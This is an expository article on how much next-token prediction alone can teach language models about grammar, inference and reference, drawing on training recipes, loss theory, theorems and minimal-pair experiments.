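# What next-token prediction can and cannot teach about inference and reference in language

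## Background: next-token prediction and three kinds of language competence

A language model is a program, now almost always a large neural network, that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it only to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. Most of that text is human writing, and nobody tells the network what a noun is, which statements follow from which, or what any word refers to. Researchers have long disagreed about how much of this it learns anyway. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a survey of natural-language processing researchers on whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who responded, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The wording is loose enough that they may have been answering different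 questions. It helps to ask about grammar, inference and reference separately, and to ask which part of a model's training produces each.

### Prediction, and what developers add to it

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A common word like "are" is usually a single token, while a rare one like "manatee" may be split into two or three. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1.

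Given the text *The spoons in the drawer*, a decent model might give "are" a probability of 0.3, "were" 0.2 and "is" 0.005, with the rest spread over all other tokens (the numbers are invented). During training, the next token in the text is the correct answer. If it is "are", the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make "are" slightly more probable in that spot next time. The adjustment is calculated to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token. To generate text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Multiplying the token probabilities along a sentence gives a probability for the whole sentence, and many experiments on grammar and inference use only these probabilities.

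Training on next-token prediction produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, even a question. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a project that built corpora of machine-written English and Czech, shows how this differs from a chatbot. The base models continued a source text when given only its opening. The chat versions also needed an explicit request to continue, because without one they tended to analyse the passage, summarise it or answer questions about it.

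Developers get from one to the other by post-training, which covers all training after the base model is built. It usually starts with supervised tuning on example answers, which is still next-token prediction, but on instructions followed by good responses. The next stage uses human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a second network called the reward model learns to score outputs as those people would, and developers adjust the language model towards outputs that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checkers, which are programs that test, for example, whether the final number in a maths problem is right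 or whether code runs.

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the full training recipe. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe three stages of base training: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on another 100 billion chosen to improve maths, code and question answering, and training on a further 50 or 100 billion to help the model handle long documents. Post-training then consists of supervised tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Base training took about 47 days for the larger of the two models, which has 32 billion parameters, and post-training took about nine.

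### Grammar, inference and reference

Finish the example: *The spoons in the drawer are clean.*

Grammatical competence is sensitivity to which strings are well formed in a language. Someone who has it accepts *The spoons in the drawer are clean* and rejects *The spoons in the drawer is clean*, even though both are understandable. Linguists call two such sentences a minimal pair. This pair is slightly tricky because the noun next to the verb, "drawer", is singular, so anyone who matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is".

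Inferential competence is mastery of relations between sentences. The example entails *There is cutlery in the drawer*, which means the example cannot be true unless that sentence is also true. It contradicts *The drawer is empty* and leaves open whether the forks are clean. The cutlery inference requires knowing that spoons are cutlery, which a person could learn from a dictionary without ever handling a spoon.

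Referential competence is the ability to connect words to the things they stand for. To check the claim that the spoons in a drawer are clean, for example, someone has to open the drawer, tell the spoons from a whisk, and inspect them.

The split between inference and reference comes from the philosopher Diego Marconi's book *Lexical Competence* (1997). According to *Word Meaning*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Marconi co-wrote, inferential competence covers inferences that depend on word meaning, as well as synonymy and the relation of a kind to its subkinds. Referential competence covers naming (calling a horse "horse") and application (answering "Are there any spoons in the drawer?"). People have both, in proportions that vary from word to word. A zoologist can usually draw more inferences about manatees than a layman, but a layman who has spent her life among them may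 be better at recognising one than a scientist who knows them from books.

Marconi holds that inferential and referential competence are independent, and the main evidence is from brain damage. Many patients do badly at naming what they see while their inferences stay more or less intact. The reverse is rarer. In 1976, Heilman and colleagues described a stroke patient who could not do any task that required inference from word meaning but named 23 of 25 common objects on sight. In a 2012 study of 61 patients with lesions affecting language, Kemmerer and colleagues found 14 whose referential abilities had survived better than their inferential ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the cases separate inference from naming *by sight*, but it is less clear that they separate it from reference in general, and brain imaging has been inconclusive so far. Still, the cases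 show that, at least in people, success at inference does not guarantee success at naming.

Applying the distinction to language models is complicated because Marconi was describing an ability of individual speakers. The Brains blog post *lexical competence*, which discusses his book, says that a side effect of his approach is to shift attention from reference, a "somewhat mysterious" relation between words and the world, to something more observable. A text-only model fails that observable standard because it has no camera and cannot look at objects. But philosophers also ask whether a speaker's words refer to something, and words can refer even when the speaker has very little ability of this kind. A person who knows almost nothing about Aristotle and wrongly says that he was a great warrior has still said something false *about Aristotle*, because the name reached that person through a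 chain of earlier speakers going back to Aristotle himself. Most of the dispute over reference in language models is about this second question.

(A coarser division is also in circulation. Mitchell and Krakauer use it when they grant models "formal" competence, meaning fluent and grammatical output, and deny them "functional" competence, meaning robust understanding and use of language in the real world. Functional competence in that sense runs inference and reference together.)

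### Five positions and a sixth

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the literature by which competences each side grants, to which models, and on what grounds. By syntax he means patterns of which word forms follow which. He finds five positions that people have actually defended:

1. Syntax only: language models have no semantics of any kind (John Searle; Emily Bender and Alexander Koller).
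2. Inference only: models master relations among expressions, but their words are not about anything in the world (William Rapaport; Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill).
3. Reference through internal structure: a model's internal representations are organised enough like the world for its words to refer to things in it (Ellie Pavlick; Holger Lyre; Søgaard himself in earlier work).
4. Reference through communicative chains: a model's words refer because it got them from people whose words already referred (Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever; Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen).
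5. Reference for chatbots only: prediction gives a model inference, and reference can arrive only with human feedback (Patrick Butlin; Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière).

The sixth view, his own, is that base models and chatbots have both inference and reference, and that reference has both internal and external causes.

This classification is Søgaard's, and not everyone on the list would accept it. He suspects that defenders of the first position hold the second, and he notes that Cappelen and Dever do not discuss language models explicitly. The fifth position puts the dividing line exactly where post-training begins, so tests on a chatbot alone cannot show whether that line is in the right place.

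### Why a fluent chatbot is poor evidence

If you ask a 2026 chat model whether clean spoons in a drawer mean that the drawer has cutlery in it, it will say yes and explain why. Any of the training stages above could have contributed to that answer. Supervised tuning has given the model thousands of examples of people's questions with good answers, and automatic checkers have rewarded it for correct conclusions. Ettinger and colleagues saw gains at each of the three post-training stages when they trained the version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning before answering.

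Post-training doesn't account for everything that looks like an assistant either. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes an experiment on Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, which are both available in base and chat versions. The experimenters found a direction in the chat versions' internal activations that corresponds to behaving as the assistant, then pushed the base models' activations along it while the models completed sentences about their own purpose and character. The completions tended towards helpful human types. So a good part of the assistant seems to come from human characters already present in the base model, with post-training adding further associations such as being an AI. Testing only the chatbot can't show which traits came from the base model and which from post-training.

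Testing only base models is a less clean remedy than it was a few years ago, because newer base models may have been trained on the output of other language models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, as relatively "clean", and warns that nobody can rule out such training for more recent ones such as Llama or Mistral. Olmo 3's training did include such output. According to the published composition of its 100-billion-token midtraining mix, about 6% is instruction data and about 8% is "thinking traces", worked-out reasoning of the kind chat models produce. About 57% of the mix is labelled "synthetic". Much of that is machine-written, though one large instruction set comes from templates filled with existing test questions. GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, a chat version of Qwen2.5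 wrote questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini produced reasoning traces.

This is under 2% of all the tokens Olmo 3 saw, but it has a measurable effect. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining on an intermediate mix with and without the instruction data and thinking traces, holding the number of tokens constant. Including this data improved the base model's results on every group of tests. The average rose from 48.8 to 50.7 and the maths score from 43.1 to 48.7. They also found that some of their data contained test questions from standard benchmarks, sometimes whole test sets, and removed what they detected. Leaving those questions in would have inflated the scores on some benchmarks.

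Olmo 3's base model is still, strictly speaking, a product of next-token prediction, because the training text changed but the task did not. However, a recent base model mostly bears on the claim that prediction is enough for inference, which is weaker than the claim that predicting *human* text is enough. Human feedback can also affect such a model indirectly. A model that learns to predict GPT-4.1's reasoning traces is imitating a system that post-training had already shaped, so it can pick up some of what people rewarded in GPT-4.1 without being rewarded itself.

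### Evidence that isolates prediction

Open models with saved checkpoints, which are copies of the network from successive points in training, let researchers compare a model before and after a given stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models from four developers with their final post-trained versions. For three of them, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, the training data are known and there is a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. OLMo 3 is especially useful because its developers trained three lines from the same 7-billion-parameter base, one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one with reinforcement learning but no supervised tuning. Researchers can also compare models of different sizes. The inventory in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) includes OLMo 2 at four sizes, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, each with base, supervised and preference-tuned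 versions. Ettinger and colleagues also released intermediate checkpoints from base training, so researchers can test OLMo 3 before midtraining added the instruction mix, although the earlier training data still include whatever machine-written text was already on the web.

A base model only continues text, so it may fail a question-and-answer test for reasons unrelated to what it has learned. Success is therefore stronger evidence about what the model has learned than failure is, and comparing the probabilities it assigns to two sentences is usually a fairer test than asking it a question.

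Training a model from scratch lets researchers choose its training text. Most such models are small, so it is practical to train several that differ in one respect. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish from before 1918, describes TiMaGPT, a series of twelve small English models, each trained only on text published before a cutoff year between 2011 and 2022. Other models are larger and use much older text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model of 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913 and report reasonable performance on language understanding. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on no text later than 1930. Its base version was trained on 260 billion tokens, according to Willison (2026). A separate chat version was tuned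 on instructions and responses drawn from reference works of the period, so here too only the base version is evidence of what prediction alone can teach.

No chatbot wrote any of that text, provided the dates are right. A modern preface to an old book can slip through, and Luo and colleagues had to filter heavily for date. These models also have much less training data. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of Olmo 3's pretraining data, and the 1913 model was trained on less than a hundredth. If one of these models lacks some competence, the reason may be too little text rather than a limit on what prediction can teach.

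Theorems avoid the problem of contaminated text because they need no trained model. Their proofs start from an assumption about how people choose what to write and derive what a perfect predictor's probabilities would contain, for instance whether they would determine which sentences entail which. The conclusions apply to real text only as far as the assumption about writers is accurate. No trained network is a perfect predictor, so how close a real one comes has to be measured.

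## What the next-token objective rewards

The next-token objective is the average, over all the tokens of the training text, of the penalty for giving the actual token a low probability. For documents of $n$ tokens, Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, use a definition equivalent to

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\frac{\ell_1+\ell_2+\dots+\ell_n}{n}\right], \qquad \ell_i = -\log q(x_i \mid c_i)$$

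where $p$ is the distribution that the text comes from, $q$ is the model, $\ell_i$ is the penalty at token $x_i$, and $c_i$ is everything before that token. This is the cross-entropy loss. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Since $\log q = \log p - \log(p/q)$, the loss splits into two parts:

$$n\,L(q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the text, meaning how unpredictable it is even to someone who knows the exact probabilities. After *She opened the drawer and took out a*, many words are possible, and training cannot remove that uncertainty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text, the average of $\log(p/q)$. It is never negative, it is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is the only one of the two terms that training can reduce.

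In every context that occurs in the text, a perfect model gives each possible next word the same probability that writers do, so it still won't guess every word correctly. If writers continue a certain context with "spoon" 60% of the time, the model gives "spoon" a probability of 0.6. Matching these probabilities is very demanding, because what people write next depends on grammar, the topic, what they have already said and what they believe. Nobody knows the exact entropy of real text, so you can't tell from the loss alone how far a model is from perfect.

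### How much structure is worth

Suppose a text begins *The keys to the cabinet* and continues with "are". A model that tracks the subject gives "are" a probability of 0.8 and pays a penalty of 0.22 nats. A model that follows the nearest noun gives it 0.2 and pays 1.61. The difference is 1.39 nats, which is a lot for one token. But if such a case comes up once in 1,000 tokens, the difference in average loss is 0.0014 nats per token, out of a total of perhaps 2 or 3. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is typical.)

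The nearest-noun rule is also right most of the time. Suppose one token in 20 is a verb that has to agree in number, and the rule is wrong for one such verb in 50. Compared with a model that splits its probability evenly between singular and plural, a model that tracks the subject gains 0.47 nats per verb, and one that uses the nearest noun gains 0.44. The nearest-noun rule therefore achieves 94% of the gain from tracking the subject.

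At this rate, the last 6% would still amount to nearly six billion misleading cases in a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's pretraining data, and each pushes the parameters in the same direction. A model would probably learn the shortcut first and, if it has the capacity, the rule later. The overall loss would barely change when it learned the rule, which is why linguists test agreement directly.

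Next-token prediction can teach a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, to compute information at one token that helps predict later tokens, even if it doesn't help predict the next one. In the cabinet sentence, knowing that "keys" is plural doesn't help predict the next token, "to", but it does help predict the verb. Later positions in a transformer use the internal states computed at earlier ones, so training to reduce the penalty at the verb also adjusts what the network computes at "keys".

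Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained small models on simple children's stories with and without the signal from later tokens. The loss was 2.53 with the signal and 3.29 without it. Probes, small classifiers that read a property off a network's internal activations, recovered word classes and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model. Models can therefore learn the simplest syntax without the signal from later tokens, although they apparently need it to produce coherent stories.

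### The compression argument

A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, because a standard coding scheme spends about $-\log_2 q$ bits on a token to which the model gives probability $q$. A popular argument that prediction leads to understanding starts from this fact. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, which take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. Its pretraining text, even compressed to 2 nats per token, would take up about 2 terabytes, roughly thirty times the model's size. The model can't store all that, so it has to exploit regularities in the text. According to the argument, the regularities that save the most space are those of the grammar, the world, and the people with beliefs about it that produced the text.

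The premise is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because shortcuts also compress text. The nearest-noun rule compresses text very well for its size, even though no writer follows it. A network only has to learn some set of regularities that it can represent and that training can find.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested the related idea that compression favours truth. He trained transformers from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In some corpora the errors were random. In others, one false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem. A network has to memorise random errors one by one, whereas a consistent false rule may be as short as the true one. If the model favours whatever compresses best, it should prefer correct solutions to random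 errors but show no preference between the true rule and an equally short false one.

This is roughly what happened, though the effect was small. Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. On this measure, a model that copies the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50%. The usual method compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, which inflates the score. If there are ten possible errors, a model that copies frequencies gives each error 5% and the correct solution 50%, so the correct solution is more probable in every comparison. On Krestnikov's measure, the model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% against random errors, while smaller models showed no preference on that corpus. Against the consistent false rules, models of all four sizes scored between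 43.5% and 48.8%, and closer to 50% when he compared only solutions of equal length.

Two further experiments failed to show that compression was the cause. In one of them, Krestnikov gradually increased the number of constants needed to store a false rule from one to 64. The correct share didn't rise; it was 55.6% at one constant and 51.3% at 64. Oddly, the model slightly favored correct answers even over the one-constant version, which is itself a single consistent rule, and he has no explanation for that. The share did depend on whether the model could predict which wrong answer would appear. When one visible digit of the problem determined the error, the correct share fell to about 43%, and it stayed there in models of up to 3 billion parameters. Lower confidence in the right answer might account for some of that drop.

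Krestnikov now treats compression as a motivation for the work, not as a mechanism he has measured. The experiments use small models and artificial maths, but their results fit the loss formula. The objective rewards whatever is predictable, so truth has an advantage mainly where the errors follow no consistent pattern.

### A theorem about longer passages

Cao and Vempala prove that, under idealised conditions, small errors on single tokens don't add up to bad paragraphs. They define a checker as a program of limited size that reads a genuine opening and the next $k$ tokens and outputs 1 if it detects something wrong. The checker's advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations than for the real ones, averaged over positions in genuine documents. They show that minimising next-token loss at a suitable network size yields a model against which no such checker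 has an advantage above a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$. The required size doesn't depend on document length.

Their proof turns any successful checker into a better predictor. Suppose a checker has advantage $\alpha$. The proof adjusts the model by multiplying its probability for each $k$-token continuation by $e^{-\alpha}$ if the checker flags that continuation, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. This lowers the loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$, and a slightly larger network can compute the adjusted model. So if a slightly larger network can't lower the loss by that much, no checker with that advantage exists, and we can conclude this without searching for one or knowing what it would check for. The loss starts no higher than the logarithm of the vocabulary size and can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of such drops are possible. Therefore, if a network size is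 picked at random from a wide enough range, there is a probability of at least 0.9 that no checker has that advantage at that size.

That last point makes the theorem interesting for language. If a small network can verify agreement or a step in a derivation, then a good enough predictor has to get it mostly right, even though no one trained it specifically for either task.

The conditions are strong, though. The theorem is about recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformer. It assumes that training finds the lowest loss available at a given size, and it includes no estimate of how much text this takes. The network's running time can grow exponentially with $k$. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some texts, such as a prompt that asks for the prime factors of a large number, followed by the answer. A writer can easily produce such a text by choosing the primes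 first and multiplying them, and a checker can easily verify it by multiplying them again. But a model that predicts from left to right has to factor the number.

Like the loss, the advantage is an average over positions, so rare structure has little effect on it. If the nearest-noun model gives singular verbs a probability of 0.8 after *The keys to the cabinet*, a checker that looks one token ahead and flags this error has an advantage of only 0.0008. The theorem's bound on network size grows with $1/\epsilon^4$, so a guarantee against such a small flaw may require a very large network.

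### Learning from contexts that never repeat

A theorem about outputs doesn't explain how a network comes to treat similar words alike. One old explanation is that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves a version of this for token prediction. The distance between two tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the network, roughly matches how much the distributions of their contexts differ. The error in this match shrinks as prediction improves and grows as the rarer of the two tokens gets rarer. "Fork" and "spoon" should therefore end up close together, but so should "hot" and "cold", which share many contexts despite having opposite meanings. Close embeddings therefore don't imply the same meaning. Wang's idealised analysis mostly ignores the effects of limited data and imperfect training.

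Long contexts almost never recur, so a network typically sees a given page of text with exactly one continuation. It therefore can't learn that two pages are similar by noticing that the same words follow both. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) point out in *Structure Before Collapse* that existing theory makes this problem look worse, because it predicts that when every input has a single correct label, training should eventually push inputs with different labels equally far apart and erase any similarity of meaning between them.

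They trained small transformers on three artificial languages in which every context was unique. In the simplest, the network had to map 800 inputs such as "768 Dark_Red Small_Circle" to eight labels such as "Red_Circle". Nothing in the labels makes Red_Circle closer to Red_Square than to Blue_Star. Early in training, the networks nevertheless arranged the inputs by shared colour and shape. After thousands more passes over the same data, this arrangement largely gave way to the equal spacing that theory predicts. A language with classes of subjects and verbs gave a similar result. So did a language in which tree structure determined which earlier word mattered, although some of the early arrangement survived in that one.

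Developers usually train language models for far fewer passes than this, but Zhao and colleagues leave open whether real models stay in the early phase. They also note that the first few words of a document recur across a corpus, and these short contexts may help semantic structure begin to form.

### Predicting a mixture of speakers

The distribution $p$ isn't any one person's usage. It mixes textbooks, forum arguments, novels, propaganda and jokes, and a perfect predictor reproduces the mixture. For speakers $s$,

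$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_s p(s \mid \text{context})\; p(\text{next} \mid s, \text{context})$$

The next-token objective can reward a model for becoming less accurate after it sees a mistake. In a hypothetical corpus of quiz answers, 30% of the writers are careless and get half their answers wrong, while the others get 5% wrong. For the first answer on a page, the best possible prediction gives a wrong answer a probability of 18.5%. If that answer is wrong, the probability that the writer is careless rises to 81%, and the best prediction gives a wrong second answer a probability of 41%.

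Krestnikov found the effect of frequency in his own corpora. When a consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the models gave the false solution a higher probability than the true one in 72% of pairs, and this rose to 90% of pairs when the rule supplied 80%. Mixed sources are plausibly one cause of hallucination, in which language models produce fluent false statements. But the formula also rewards a model for working out what kind of person is writing and what that person believes, which is useful knowledge about people even where the beliefs are false.

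### Contexts outside the text

The loss averages over contexts drawn from $p$, so a context that no writer would produce contributes nothing to it. Two models with identical losses can continue such a context in completely different ways. Training also covers only a sample of the contexts that writers might produce. Networks often continue new contexts sensibly because of how they generalise, which depends on their design and training procedure as well as on the objective.

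A model can easily stray from the kind of text it was trained on when it continues its own output. If it has a 1% chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%, and after an error it may be continuing something that nobody would have written. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) consider this familiar criticism superficial because it assumes that the model has already learned to predict accurately, in which case a program that catches errors and backtracks might fix the problem. Their own concern was that training can fail to produce an accurate predictor in the first place.

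### Training on correct prefixes

When a model learns to predict the fifth word of a sentence, it sees the real first four words, not its own guesses. Researchers call this teacher forcing, and *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes it as still the implicit standard for transformer language models. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed that it can keep a model from learning what it is supposed to learn.

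One test of next-token prediction uses a star-shaped graph, with several paths of equal length leading out from a centre. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the end of one path, and the model has to write out that path from the centre. The first step is hard because choosing the right branch requires tracing the path back from its end. Every later step is easy because teacher forcing supplies the previous node, so the model only has to look up the next one. Once the model has learned this lookup, only the first step still trains it to search, and one token provides very little signal for learning a multi-step search.

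Models trained on 200,000 examples fitted them perfectly, but on new graphs with $d$ paths their accuracy was about $1/d$, the rate expected from guessing. When the experimenters supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it was correct. Training on the reversed path, which starts at the named end and needs no search, greatly improved learning. Hiding the correct prefix also greatly improved learning, but only on some of the easier graphs.

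Something similar could happen in language wherever a writer settles a later passage before an earlier one. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that it happens in a novel whose opening conflict depends on a backstory revealed later, but they did not test this. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) extends the argument to simpler tasks, such as naming two siblings and then their parent, where it is natural to choose the parent first. Subject-verb agreement does not usually pose this problem, because the subject comes before the verb and so the correct prefix contains what the model needs.

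Later work has narrowed the result. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed the failure on graphs of only nine nodes, but made the task learnable with small changes that mostly kept ordinary next-token training. One change was to mask or replace some of the correct tokens in the prefix, which forces the model to look up several connections in a row and so trains it on part of the search. The models succeeded less often as the graphs grew.

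Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, had a network memorise one large graph in its weights instead of reading a new graph in each prompt. They trained it on single connections and some complete paths, and it then found paths it had never seen whole. Its embeddings reflected distances across the graph, even between nodes that had never appeared together in training. The ordinary next-token objective was therefore enough for planning over a graph the network had learned thoroughly. The original failure on new graphs in the prompt still stands for unmodified training.

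## Grammar learned from prediction

A base model outputs only probabilities, so tests of its grammar usually start from them. But probability and grammaticality are different. In 1957 Noam Chomsky made up the sentence *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, which was then extremely unlikely to appear in any text. English speakers still recognise it as grammatical, and they reject *Furiously sleep ideas green colorless*. Language models also give some probability to every string, however garbled, so ungrammatical strings can't be identified by a probability of zero.

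### What a minimal pair measures

Researchers usually avoid this problem by comparing the two sentences in a minimal pair. The Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (BLiMP) has about 67,000 English pairs, generated from templates. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

Researchers used this method for years with only a brief, informal justification. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, derive it from a simple model of how people write. A writer has a message $m$ in mind and words it either correctly ($g=1$) or with an error ($g=0$). The probability of a string $s$ adds up all the ways it could have come about:

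$$P(s)=\sum_{m,\,g} P(s\mid m,g)\;P(g\mid m)\;P(m)$$

$P(m)$ is how likely someone is to express the message $m$, $P(g\mid m)$ is how likely their grammar is to be right or wrong, as $g$ specifies, and $P(s\mid m,g)$ is how likely they are then to use the exact wording $s$.

Their toy example has eight strings, made by choosing "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: *The moon emerges*, *A moon emerges* and *The moons emerge*. People write about one moon far more often than about several. GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, gave the ungrammatical *The moon emerge* a higher probability than the grammatical *The moons emerge*.

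A perfect predictor could do the same. Suppose the writers of a corpus intend to write *The moon emerges* 1,000 times and *The moons emerge* 5 times, but drop the final *-s* of "emerges" 1% of the time. *The moon emerge* then occurs about 10 times and *The moons emerge* about 5 times, so the error is the more probable string.

A good minimal pair removes this effect by keeping the message the same. If errors are rare, the probability of a grammatical string $s$ is roughly the probability of its message $m^*$. An ungrammatical string $s'$, one error away, has roughly the same probability multiplied by the error rate $\epsilon$ and a factor $A$, which depends mainly on how many other errors the writer could have made:

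$$\log P(s)\approx\log P(m^*),\qquad \log P(s')\approx\log P(m^*)+\log\epsilon+\log A$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels the effect of the message and leaves only the effect of the error. This requires both strings to suggest the same message. *The moon emerge* looks like a slip for *The moon emerges*, so comparing it with *The moons emerge* reflects a difference in message as well as grammar. Hu and colleagues include that pair among the seven minimal pairs in their example because the strings differ by one edit. The pair fits poorly with their definition, which also requires that the faulty string very probably carry the same message as the correct one.

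They derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. The English models were GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.

The first prediction was that the two sentences in a pair would have correlated probabilities, because they share a message. They did, and the correlation weakened as the sentences differed more in meaning. This is fairly weak evidence about grammar, because two sentences with nearly all their words in common would probably have correlated probabilities even in a model that had learned no grammar.

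The second, more informative prediction is that the gap in log-probability within a pair should correlate with the gap in how acceptable people find the two sentences. People had rated each sentence by itself on a seven-point scale. Hu and colleagues first discarded the pairs that differed most in wording. For example, one of the original English pairs matched a sentence about bruised apples with *The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence*. Among the remaining pairs, the gaps correlated in both English and Chinese. In English, the correlation weakened as the two sentences diverged in meaning, but Chinese showed no clear weakening.

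The third prediction is that probability will separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once the pairs are broken up and mixed together. Hu and colleagues measured separation as the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, where 0.5 means no separation. They tried raw probability and four scores that adjust it for length, word frequency or both, and none achieved a separation above 0.75. The same models chose correctly in about 80% of the matched pairs. The two figures are on the same scale, so the best adjusted scores did only slightly worse than the matched comparison, although the two tests don't cover exactly the same sentences.

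### Judging a sentence on its own

Leivada, Dentella and Günther argued in 2024 that a model that can judge a sentence only by comparing it with another already differs from a competent speaker, who can hear a single sentence and tell that something is wrong. They say that if probability reveals a model's grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

No model could pass that test on raw probability. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most a million strings can have a probability of one in a million or more. A language has no longest sentence, so infinitely many grammatical sentences must be less probable than any given ungrammatical string. This argument doesn't rule out a threshold on a length-adjusted score, but Hu and colleagues' adjusted scores didn't produce a good threshold either.

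Researchers can also ask the model directly whether a sentence is grammatical. Dentella, Günther and Leivada did this with three models in 2023 and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards "yes". Hu and colleagues reply that the question also tests whether the model knows what "grammatical" means and whether it can answer questions truthfully. A model that had never seen the word would fail, whatever it had learned about agreement. This reply seems right for base models.

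Prompts can also be too hard for people. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) discuss an example in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to 25 commentaries on an earlier article of theirs about language models and linguistics. In a prompt by Murphy and colleagues, "glart" means both a kind of alien and "to please", and the model has to say whether *Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts* is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, who are professional linguists, weren't sure. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer Murphy and colleagues wanted, but it is a chat model with extensive post-training, so its success is little evidence of what prediction teaches.

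Roni Katzir raises a deeper objection: he holds that the distinction between a likely sentence and a correct one is "entirely foreign" to language models. The derivation from messages and errors doesn't fully address this objection. It explains how an experimenter can isolate the effect of grammar by holding the message fixed, but a model could show that effect without representing grammar separately from everything else that makes a string likely. To find out what a model has learned, researchers need to test it on new kinds of sentences or examine its internals.

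### Hierarchical rules and linear shortcuts

English questions are a classic test case. To turn *My walrus does move the dogs that do wait* into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front, which gives *Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?* Two rules give this result. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, while a hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, which requires grouping the words into phrases.

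The hierarchical rule turns *My walrus who doesn't sing does move* into *Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?*, while the linear rule turns it into *Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?* If a network was trained to form questions only from sentences where the rules agree, its output for this sentence shows which rule it learned.

McCoy and colleagues ran this test on recurrent networks in 2018 and 2020. The networks generally learned the linear rule, and only a design whose input included the sentence's phrase structure reliably learned the hierarchical one. Later studies found the same failure in transformers. In 2023, Murty and colleagues reported that transformers could learn the hierarchical rule if training continued long after they had fitted the training examples perfectly.

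Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues noticed in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) that the studies had used different training objectives. The networks that failed had been trained to produce a question from a statement, with a penalty only on the question's tokens. Murty and colleagues had used ordinary next-token prediction, which applied the penalty to every token of both sentences. In the first walrus example, the penalty would apply to 21 tokens instead of 10.

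Ahuja and colleagues tested whether the training objective matters by training small transformers from scratch with five objectives. The five tasks were English questions, German questions, passives, changes of tense, and subject-verb agreement. A network that follows the linear rule, which relies on word order rather than sentence structure, scores 100% on familiar sentence types and 0% on new ones. Almost all the networks scored nearly perfectly on the familiar types, but only those trained on next-token prediction scored consistently high on the new types across all five tasks.

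With next-token prediction, accuracy on English questions and tense changes averaged about 75% over five training runs. Only some runs reached 100%, even though the runs differed only in their random starting point. Recurrent networks learned the hierarchical rule for questions through next-token prediction but not through the older method.

The agreement task resembles the earlier nearest-noun example, except that every training example fitted both the shortcut and the real rule. The networks still mostly matched the verb to its subject.

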